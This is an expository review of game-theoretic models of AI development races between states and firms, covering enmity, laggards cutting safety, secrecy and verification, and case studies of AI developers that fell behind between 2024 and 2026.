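The laggard starts to deploy once enmity reaches about 0.42, close to the 0.44 from the single-decision model. The risk of disaster then rises about sixfold. Catching up would make the laggard careful again, because at level 2 it could have nearly the same chance of success with a version it understands much better. At an enmity of 0.8, this advantage of a tie mostly disappears because even tied rivals use their strongest versions, which is why these numbers fall outside the conditions of Proposition 2.

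At an enmity of 0.3, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, consistent with Proposition 2, but only by about 0.02 percentage points. The difference is larger if the leader waits too. For example, when knowledge advances by a level in 25% of rounds and enmity is 0.12, the risk is 1.1% with a gap and 2.6% with a tie. That difference is still small compared with the change in risk when a laggard starts to gamble. A policymaker would need to know the size of these differences as well as which position is more dangerous, and Proposition 2 establishes only the latter.

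The results are also close to a best case. The race can have several equilibria, and among those in which both states follow the same plan and respond only to current knowledge levels, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe focus on the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Real rivals may fail to coordinate on it.

### How the leader responds

A leader has no reason to hurry if the laggard waits. In the example, the leader's weaker version will nearly always win eventually, with about a 4% risk of disaster along the way. Once the laggard starts deploying, each further round gives it another chance to win or cause a disaster. The leader can reduce this danger by deploying its strongest version, because the leader tries first and that version is more likely to end the race.

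At an enmity of 0.7, the leader switches to the strongest version. This raises the total risk of disaster from 23% to 32%, but it cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 28% to 15%, so the leader's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.43 to 0.42. At an enmity of 0.6, losing to the laggard would be less bad for the leader, so it stays with the weaker version.

A reckless leader can also make the laggard reckless. At an enmity of 0.4, the laggard waits if the leader is careful, but would deploy if the leader used its strongest version. A reckless leader may well cause a disaster anyway, so the laggard has less to lose by taking a risk of its own.

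### Safer technology can bring the laggard back

The laggard compares its stakes with δ₀, so reducing δ₀ can lead it to deploy. The added danger from its attempts may then outweigh the benefit of safer technology. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give an example in which enmity is 0.3 and low-tech performance is 0.5. The laggard waits if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 17%. Once the risk falls below that level, the laggard deploys, and the overall chance of disaster jumps.

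The same can happen in the race worked out above. At an enmity of 0.3, suppose safety research cuts δ₀ from 11% to 7%. The laggard now deploys, the leader responds with its strongest version, and the chance of disaster rises from 3.9% to 20%. To make the race safer than before, the research would have to cut δ₀ to about 1.3%.

If enmity is 0.6, the same research lowers the risk from 23% to 20% when there is a gap, because the laggard was going to deploy anyway. It would also tempt tied rivals to use their strongest versions. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderately hostile states that are still holding back than between bitter enemies. The paper doesn't conclude that states should avoid safety research, but it suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share results until the improvement is large, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states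 have a better alternative to the most powerful one.

### Where the danger comes from

The laggard in this model is dangerous because it knows less than the leader. In two later models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin*, the risk instead depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, so a firm that is catching up adds no danger of its own until it takes the lead.

The better assumption depends on the technology. A badly tested weapon may be dangerous even if it is primitive, in which case the less experienced state is more likely to have an accident. If the main danger is that a system becomes too capable to control, the leader poses the greater risk, although fear of the laggard may still make it move faster.

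Another disagreement is over whether the risk of a shared disaster restrains states from deploying. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not, however terrible the disaster would be. Suppose that one of the two states is sure to deploy soon, and that whichever deploys first has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins. A state that lets its rival go first faces the same 11% risk of disaster as if it had gone first, plus an 89% chance of defeat. Because the risk of disaster is the same either way, making the disaster worse doesn't change which choice is better.

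In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the risk of disaster does restrain the laggard, because waiting makes a disaster less likely. In the paper's example, each attempt by the careful leader has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 11% for the laggard. Tan instead assumes that the second state to deploy gets almost nothing and can't avoid the catastrophe by holding back. A laggard that believed this about its rival would have little reason to wait, even if it were wrong.

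### Why waiting is not the same as quitting

A firm that quits a patent race does so to save effort. The incapable laggard in this model never quits, because research takes no effort and advances at a fixed rate. It keeps learning but delays deployment, which would probably fail or end in disaster. The model is therefore evidence about when a laggard will cut corners, but not about when it will stop investing.

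Adding a cost of staying in the race could lead the laggard to deploy or to quit, depending on whether it can leave. Suppose enmity is 0.4, low-tech performance is 0.25 and δ₀ is 0.11. If the laggard expects to lose anyway, it can save at most 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, by deploying. That is less than δ₀, so it waits. Now suppose staying in the race costs it another 0.05. If it can't leave, its expected loss from waiting rises to 0.45. Deploying can now save it up to 0.45 × 0.25, which is just over 0.11, so it deploys. If it can leave, its expected loss is 0.40 from quitting and 0.11 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.41, from deploying once and quitting if that fails, so it quits.

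Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note that a state might deploy early just to end an expensive race, but they expect this to be rare because investing in another technology or source of power would usually be cheaper.

In their race, either side can win from any position, and no lead is large enough to end the race by itself. If the race instead ended when the laggard gave up, they expect that both effort and corner-cutting would be highest near that point, because a little more progress would matter most there.

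This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. They expect such a race to resemble the one in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004), where two firms compete to innovate without end. Hörner finds that a firm invests when it is behind, to stop its rival from getting away, and when it is far enough ahead, to make its lead last, so competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. That fits the prediction about effort, but the firms choose only how hard to work, not whether to cut corners. In Liu's race, described earlier, both sides may gamble when the laggard is about to quit. Gambling is closer to cutting corners, although the gambles in that race can't cause a disaster.

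### When research has a cost

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion paper, does include the cost of research. It models two states that pay for AI research in every round. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and one will eventually be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both.

A laggard with almost no hope of making the final breakthrough quits if the immediate benefits of research are small, but continues however far behind it is if they are large. In one of the paper's examples, each round of research costs a state 1, plus an average of 0.25 from the accidents it causes, and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.45 per round to the laggard from then on, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. A round of research is therefore worth about 3.4 on average and costs 1.25,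 so the laggard continues even if it is certain to lose the race.

The leader may be able to persuade the laggard to leave the race. Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries in exchange for the laggard stopping its own research. Their model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that agree not to develop nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Cash payments would not work as well, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

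In the same example, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather race if it is only one behind, and the leader would rather race if the gap is three or more, because it is very likely to win. A larger lead can leave the leader with no reason to offer the laggard anything to stop, while the laggard stays in the race for the immediate benefits of research.

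### Private disasters, more levels and more rivals

In one of three variations that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe used to test their results, a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as with the private gambles of the earlier contests. Their example is the American military's rapid switch to new aircraft during the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The main results still hold. A laggard facing certain defeat makes the same calculation as before, since it was already counting only its own losses, but the leader no longer needs to hurry to prevent a disaster caused by its rival.

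Another variation removes the safe final level, so a state at level 3 can still cause a disaster. It also allows both small and large gaps between the states. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie. When either is low, a large gap is the safest.

This variation, which has three risky levels, partly answers an objection to the basic model. In the basic model, a laggard at level 1 can deploy only something it barely understands or nothing at all, but a real state that is behind can often deploy a modest version carefully. A laggard at level 2 now has that option, and the pattern still holds between large and small gaps. A laggard at level 1 still lacks it, so the model may exaggerate how reckless a distant laggard has to be.

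With three states, a single leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low. A three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. The paper conjectures that extra rivals make a tie more dangerous overall, since each state is less likely to be first to a version that is both safe and effective.

### Widening the gap on purpose

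If a capable, hostile laggard is the most dangerous kind, other countries could in principle reduce the danger by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying to compete. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe raise both possibilities and warn against treating either as general advice.

Widening the gap too little may only make matters worse. Suppose enmity is 0.6, δ₀ is 0.11, and export controls reduce the laggard's low-tech performance from 0.25 to 0.20. If the laggard otherwise expects certain defeat, it still deploys, because 0.6 × 0.20 is 0.12, which is greater than δ₀. Its chance of winning has dropped from 14% to 9%, but its chance of causing a disaster is still 11%. The controls would have to reduce low-tech performance to below about 0.18 for the laggard to hold back, or below 0.16 if they also made the laggard more hostile, raising enmity to 0.7.

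Assistance, leaks or espionage can make an incapable laggard capable before it draws level with the leader, and the risk rises as it catches up. A leader that expects to lose its advantage soon may also take more risks while it is still ahead.

In the lowest-risk equilibrium, reducing enmity never makes a disaster more likely, whereas the effects of narrowing the gap or making the technology safer depend on the other conditions. The paper therefore suggests that it may be better to build institutions that help rivals trust each other, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying an especially risky technology.

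## AI race models with visible and hidden gaps

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state decides when to deploy a technology that it may not fully understand. In an older line of models, each side chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the choice depends on what the rivals know about each other. This line began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute later published in *AI & Society*. Nobody can quit in this model, but a large lead still makes the race safer.

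### How a visible lead protects safety

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity.

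Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a lead of 0.1 gives a team as much extra speed as raising its risk of disaster by ten percentage points would.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore overtakes if

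$$s - \Delta > (1-e)\,s, \qquad \text{that is, if } \; e\,s > \Delta$$

The leader can prevent this by keeping its safety at or below Δ/e. It has no reason to go lower, and safety can't exceed 1, so

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, if enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 allows full safety. If the teams are level, both give up all safety and disaster is certain.

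In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that the laggard never wins, but when the lead is small it limits how careful the leader can be. The laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the laggard's safety is 0.1 and the two scores are equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader is fully safe, but the laggard's safety is still only 0.5. A large lead helps in this model because it lets the leader be careful, not because the laggard drops out or becomes careful itself.

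Lower enmity has the same effect as a larger lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If enmity is 0.5, firms pledge half the prize, and they consider donating the money 20% as bad as a disaster, they behave as if enmity were 0.28. A lead of 0.1 then allows a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2.

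### What happens when rivals learn the gap

Armstrong and colleagues compare the race above with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability usually matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

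| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't, so the risk is high only if both are weak. When they know both capabilities, the risk is high whenever the race is close, even between two strong teams. As the maximum capability rises, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than close pairs do, so full information is usually the most dangerous. The fourth row is an exception because enmity and the maximum capability are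 both fairly low there, and a weak team that learns its rival is much weaker can stop cutting corners.

All this assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-m\,(k_{\text{leader}} - k_{\text{laggard}})\right)}$$

where *k* is a side's score and *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the original model returns. Two level rivals choose a safety of 2/(me), or full safety if that figure is above 1, so halving decisiveness can double their safety.

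The next table compares a perfectly decisive race with one in which *m* is 10. Enmity is 0.5 in both, and each side knows the other's capability.

| Lead | Disaster risk, perfectly decisive | Leader's safety, *m* = 10 | Laggard's safety, *m* = 10 | Laggard's chance of winning, *m* = 10 | Disaster risk, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 40% | 58% |
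| 0.25 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 27% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.91 | 0.57 | 16% | 15% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.60 | under 1% | under 1% |

Luck makes close races safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. But it makes races with a lead of 0.5 more dangerous, because the laggard, which is less safe, sometimes wins, and the leader gives up a little safety to prevent that. Even a laggard that is a full unit behind cuts corners, but it hardly ever wins.

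States that learn a rival's capability may therefore find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, except in highly decisive races. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44, knowing only one's own capability becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6. Above that level, the difference in risk can be small. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, a perfectly decisive race with these values has a disaster risk of about 49.5% whether states know both capabilities or only their own.

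Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of work would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain. On this view, openness about capabilities is safer early in a race and secrecy near the end.

Each state in the model has a fixed budget and must take part, so a state that learns it is far behind can compete less only by choosing more safety. It can't save money by leaving the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and point out that most countries have never started a nuclear weapons program.

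They also consider races in which the loser's tests add to the danger, as the laggard's attempts do in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The risk is then higher whatever the states know about each other. A state's caution still slows only that state, but more of the benefit goes to its rival, so both are less careful.

### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information, in which a state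 that thinks it is weak takes more risks. They suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet lead had been real and visible.

That explanation is doubtful. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning in 1961 that it was ahead rather than behind. Even before 1961, a country that feared a Soviet first strike had good reason to build missiles whether or not it could catch up, as in Koubi's 1999 model of military races.

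The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 fits better. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite program but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Once the Soviet lead was visible and small, the American program sped up. Its first launch attempt failed in December, but it put a satellite in orbit in January 1958.

South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed in its nuclear weapons program. It finished its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, and no regional race followed. These cases show that the theory is plausible, but four or five examples chosen to illustrate a model can't test it. Most of them also concern how fast a state built weapons, whereas the model is about how much safety a state gives up.

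### Two models in which falling behind saves nothing

In both 2026 papers by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, a laggard cannot save money by quitting, so the usual discouragement effect is missing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily at a slower pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns

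$$\exp(\alpha A - \beta B)$$

If α is 2, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's profit by about 22%, whether it is far ahead or far behind. Development costs nothing and a firm that is behind adds nothing to the risk, so such a firm always races in what the paper calls the pacing equilibrium. Slowing down would also make the leader less willing to wait for it.

The leader has a harder choice. It can slow to the speed of safety research, which removes the risk but lets the rival catch up, or it can race on. Suppose, as in one of the paper's examples, that α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Time has no particular unit. For simplicity, suppose also that the rate of disaster is a constant 0.9 whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

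If the firms are level with each other and with safety research, then for each unit of current profit

$$\text{pacing together is worth } \frac{1}{3 - 0.5} = 0.40, \qquad \text{racing forever is worth } \frac{1}{3 - 1 + 0.9} = 0.345$$

Racing makes profits grow twice as fast, at a rate of 1 instead of 0.5, but risks disaster. Both firms prefer to pace together. Yet racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its position for a short period of safety.

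Now suppose one firm is ahead, its technology is level with safety research, and both firms will pace once the rival has caught up.

| Lead | Value to the leader of slowing down | Value of racing on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The leader slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29 and races if it is larger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful because the laggard is less of a threat. In the present model, a larger lead can make the leader less careful because its advantage would shrink for longer before the two firms could pace together. If the disaster rate is above 1, a leader in this position slows down whatever the gap. Someone who expects a dominant AI developer to use its lead for safety is therefore assuming either that developers sacrifice safety mainly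 to hold off rivals, or that the danger is great enough to stop a developer with no close rival from racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A gap opens only after one of them has stopped, so neither firm ever has to decide whether to keep chasing the other. The paper also assumes that a stronger rival never lowers the proportional return to a firm's own progress, and may raise it.

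One of the paper's examples shows why this assumption matters. Each firm's market share depends on the gap between the two technologies. With one set of the paper's values and a gap of 2, the leader has 88% of the market and the laggard 12%. A small step forward raises the laggard's profit at a proportional rate of 1.18 and the leader's at 0.42, since the leader has little market share left to win. But the leader gains almost five times as much money from the step because its profit is much larger.

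In the model, the only downside of progress is a greater risk of losing all future profit, and a firm with little profit has little to lose. If each step also had a fixed cost, the laggard would be the first to find it too expensive, but the model includes no such cost. The paper uses the word "discouragement" for the way progress becomes less rewarding when market share is very sensitive to the gap, but by its own formula, the reward shrinks for the leader.

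### Hidden progress and hidden stops

Secrecy does more harm in these two models than in the one-shot races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm may promise to pace as long as its rival does and to race if it sees the rival speed up. When firms can see each other's internal work only after a delay, a firm that cheats benefits for longer. In the example above, pacing lasts only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. After that long, a cheating firm would have a secret lead of 0.3, which its rival could never close. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms may gain from letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal models before release.

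In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can't immediately see whether its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground and still bears the risk of disaster until its rival notices. In one of the paper's examples, if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. If firms could see each other stop, both would stop at once.

Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will keep going whatever happens. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes an average of 3 units of time to arrive, there is still an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. With a delay of 1, each would do better to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.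 With a delay of 0.5, the news arrives fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile, and they can cooperate again.

These results don't really contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues. In a one-shot race, each side uses information about capability to judge how much safety it must give up to win, whereas in a longer race it can use information about conduct to reward restraint and punish cheating. Ideally, rivals would know whether the others were keeping to an agreement without learning how close the race was, but an inspection that reveals one will often reveal the other. The delays in patent races work differently, because the firm that is behind keeps spending until it learns that it should quit.

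### More rivals

The number of competitors matters as well as the gaps between them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts it towards speed, which raises the risk of disaster. A firm with many rivals is less likely to win, but this doesn't discourage it from racing. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate". This reasoning would also apply to a laggard, as long as taking part required little of it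 and added little to the danger.

### A concealed project outside an international limit

Suppose most countries agree to limit AI development and one keeps a secret project going. The members have to show their work to inspectors, so the people running the secret project may know roughly how far ahead the members are, but the members may not know it exists. None of these models covers a race in which only one side can see the gap, but Armstrong and colleagues' model is easy to adapt.

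If the agreement requires full safety from its members, the secret project can overtake them by cutting its own safety to just below 1 − Δ, where Δ is the members' lead. With enmity at 0.5, it prefers this to letting them win if Δ is less than 0.5. A project that is 0.1 behind wins with about a 10% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.4 behind with about a 40% risk. A project that is 0.6 behind doesn't try to overtake, because it would rather see the members succeed than accept a 60% risk. The risk of disaster is therefore highest when the secret project is just under 0.5 behind.

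The project behaves differently if it can't see the leader's position, because it then has to judge its chances from its own capability. In the version of the model where teams know only their own capability, a team with a capability of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 reduces its safety to 0.2, even if its rival is so far ahead that reducing safety can't help it win. Publishing credible evidence of the leader's position could prevent this if the lead is large, but could provoke it if the lead is small.

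A large lead discourages a trailing project only if the project must finish first to succeed. South Africa's nuclear weapons program continued for years although several countries already had nuclear weapons, because the government wanted a bomb of its own. A government may similarly want an AI system that can break into its enemies' networks or watch its own citizens, and such a system is useful even if another country has a better one. That government should continue its project as long as the capability is worth more than it costs. It also has less reason to cut corners, unless it fears discovery, because it loses nothing by finishing a year later.

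The agreement can make a hopeless race winnable for a project that does need to finish first. Suppose the leader is 2 units ahead and advances by 1 unit a year, while the project advances by a quarter of a unit. Without an agreement, the gap grows to 5 units in four years. If the agreement holds the leader at its current level, the project catches up in eight years. An agreement that slows the leaders without finding the laggards therefore weakens one reason the laggards might have quit. Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's data centers, so a trailing state might obstruct the leader instead of trying to overtake it.

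Whether the members can see the project matters most when it is close. The next table compares two cases, again with an enmity of 0.5. In one, the members don't know about the project and stay fully safe. In the other, they discover it, abandon the agreement and cut their safety just enough to stay ahead.

| Members' lead | Project hidden: who wins | Project hidden: disaster risk | Project discovered and members race: disaster risk |
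|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | project | 10% | 80% |
| 0.2 | project | 20% | 60% |
| 0.4 | project | 40% | 20% |
| 0.6 | members | 0% | 0% |

In this example, discovery makes a disaster less likely if the lead is more than a third of a unit and more likely if it is smaller. The members may still prefer to race when the lead is small, depending on how much they would mind losing. The model also leaves out other options they would have, such as imposing sanctions or inviting the country to join the agreement. A small secret team may also be worse at safety than a large open one that tries equally hard, which would make the hidden project more dangerous than the table suggests.

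The other important quantity is the time to detection relative to the lead. The project that needs eight years to catch up would still be 1.25 units behind if inspectors found it after three, so the members could resume work and stay ahead. If it had started only half a unit behind, it would have caught up after two years and been a quarter of a unit ahead when inspectors found it.

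## AI developers that fell behind: who quit, who spent more and who cut safety

A frontier model is an AI system close to the most capable of its time. Training one has become so expensive that many developers have had to decide whether to keep competing. Since 2024, several start-ups have stopped training them, Meta and xAI have spent far more to catch up, and some Chinese developers have sold slightly less capable models at lower prices. Companies choose how to explain these decisions, so it helps to compare their stated reasons with how far behind they were and what they received for changing course.

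### Start-ups that stopped training frontier models

| Developer | What it did | Stated reason | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI (US) | March 2024: turned to custom models for businesses | Demand from businesses | By its own tests, about 94% of GPT-4's average score, a year after GPT-4 came out |
| Adept (US) | June 2024: kept its software agents, gave up building general intelligence | Raising the money would take too much attention | No comparable score |
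| Character.AI (US) | August 2024: relied more on other companies' models | Other models had become available; later, cost | No comparable score |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | September 2024: turned to software that runs anyone's models | A European language model alone did not justify the investment | Far behind; its newest model was a small one |
| 01.AI (China) | January 2025: stopped training its largest models | Only big technology companies could afford them | About five months behind OpenAI on a public leaderboard |

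Cost comes up in most of these accounts, though not always at first. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) doesn't mention it. The post described a "huge opportunity" to supply businesses that wanted the model behind the company's chatbot, Pi, and announced that two of its three founders were leaving for Microsoft. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, was more direct in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). He ruled out joining a race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips and called the pursuit of AGI a distraction. He also said that Inflection was still training larger models than before, and counted it among only seven companies that led in building frontier models. By his account, Inflection had the knowledge to continue but did not want to compete on scale.

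Character.AI, which offers chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, gave two reasons for no longer training its own frontier models. Its original statement, quoted by Willison (2024), said that many more trained models were now available, so it could use other firms' models and put its own resources into the product. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, later told the *Financial Times*, as EM360Tech reports, that "It got insanely expensive to train frontier models". The two reasons fit together, because the better the model a company can rent or download, the less it gains by paying to train one. A laggard can therefore decide to stop training because the leader's models have improved, even if it still wants to sell chatbots.

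Money seems to have mattered more than the size of the gap in 01.AI's decision to stop. The company was only months behind, and one of its models had recently ranked sixth on a leaderboard of users' preferences. This resembles the patent race modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a firm just behind the leader quits because the prize can't pay for two research programs. But 01.AI could also see that several much richer companies would outlast it, so it might have quit even if it had been level with the leaders.

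Three of the five start-ups also got something for leaving, whereas quitting is worth nothing in the basic contest model. Inflection had raised $1.5 billion, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and Microsoft paid $650 million to use its models and hire most of its staff, which let Inflection pay back some of its investors. Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI and hired the founders and a fifth of the staff. Capital Brief reports that the start-up was left with enough money for 18 months. About 20 of Adept's roughly 100 employees remained after Amazon hired its leaders, according to GeekWire.

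Offers like these can end a project that was still worth continuing. A start-up that expects to gain 200 million by carrying on should accept a larger company's offer of 650 million. So these exits don't show that the founders thought they had no chance.

Not all the buyers were leaders, either. GeekWire describes Amazon as trying to counter the perception that it had fallen behind in AI. Some of what looks like discouragement among small laggards was therefore a larger laggard trying harder by hiring their researchers. Although the number of rivals fell, the total effort going into frontier models may not have fallen.

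The exits did not deter all other developers. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes investors giving billions of dollars to start-ups run by well-known researchers, although competing at the frontier takes huge computing power, access to data and tolerance for long losses. One of these founders, Yann LeCun, left Meta to work on models that reason about the real world. His choice resembles that of the laggard in Cabral's model, which does better by taking a different research path from the leader's.

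### Meta and xAI spent more

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company postponed the largest model. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centers for AI, rose from $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025.

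Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the decision in a podcast interview that September. He said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence would be the greater risk. A laggard reasons this way when it fears that losing would leave it much worse off than just missing the prize. Meta could act on that fear because it had a profitable advertising business, whereas Inflection had to ask investors for every new round of funding.

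Elon Musk's xAI started behind, releasing its first model in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT. In 2024, xAI built a data center with 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months. In July of that year, Musk wrote that xAI had to be faster than any other AI company because that was the only way to catch up.

The extra spending had mixed results. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 briefly led the testing company Artificial Analysis' index of model capability. Meta was still well behind in November 2026, when its best model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 on a newer version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The top score two weeks earlier had been 58. Muse Wonder also cost $6.95 per task to run, whereas an OpenAI model that scored 55 cost $1.27. But Meta's smaller Muse Ember matched a small Anthropic model at a third of the cost,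 so Meta was also competing on price.

These two companies show that a company can be behind the leaders for years and keep increasing its effort, provided it has money from elsewhere and a strong enough reason. Two cases are too few to show whether spending more works.

### Chinese developers: cheaper models and open weights

Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have competed actively from second place for about two years. They release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

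How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3, with no newer open-weight leader, the lag had grown to 93 days. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1) to 130 (DeepSeek-R1).

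| Measure | Gap between the best open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka: days since a closed model first matched the score | 93 days |
| Mozilla: length of task that a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Artificial Analysis, old version of its index | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis, version of October 2026 | 12 points |

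The third figure comes from The Decoder. The last two show how much the gap depends on the choice of test. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), replacing some of the tests with harder ones quadrupled the gap. On one set of difficult scientific tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34% and the best closed model completed 63%. But on a test of practical work in a computer terminal, Kimi scored higher than any other model.

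Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts open models' 4.4-month lag behind closed models into a difference in task length. The length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the arithmetic is correct. It also argues that either kind of model will do for work that would take a person less than eight hours, which explains how a developer can be clearly behind and still have customers.

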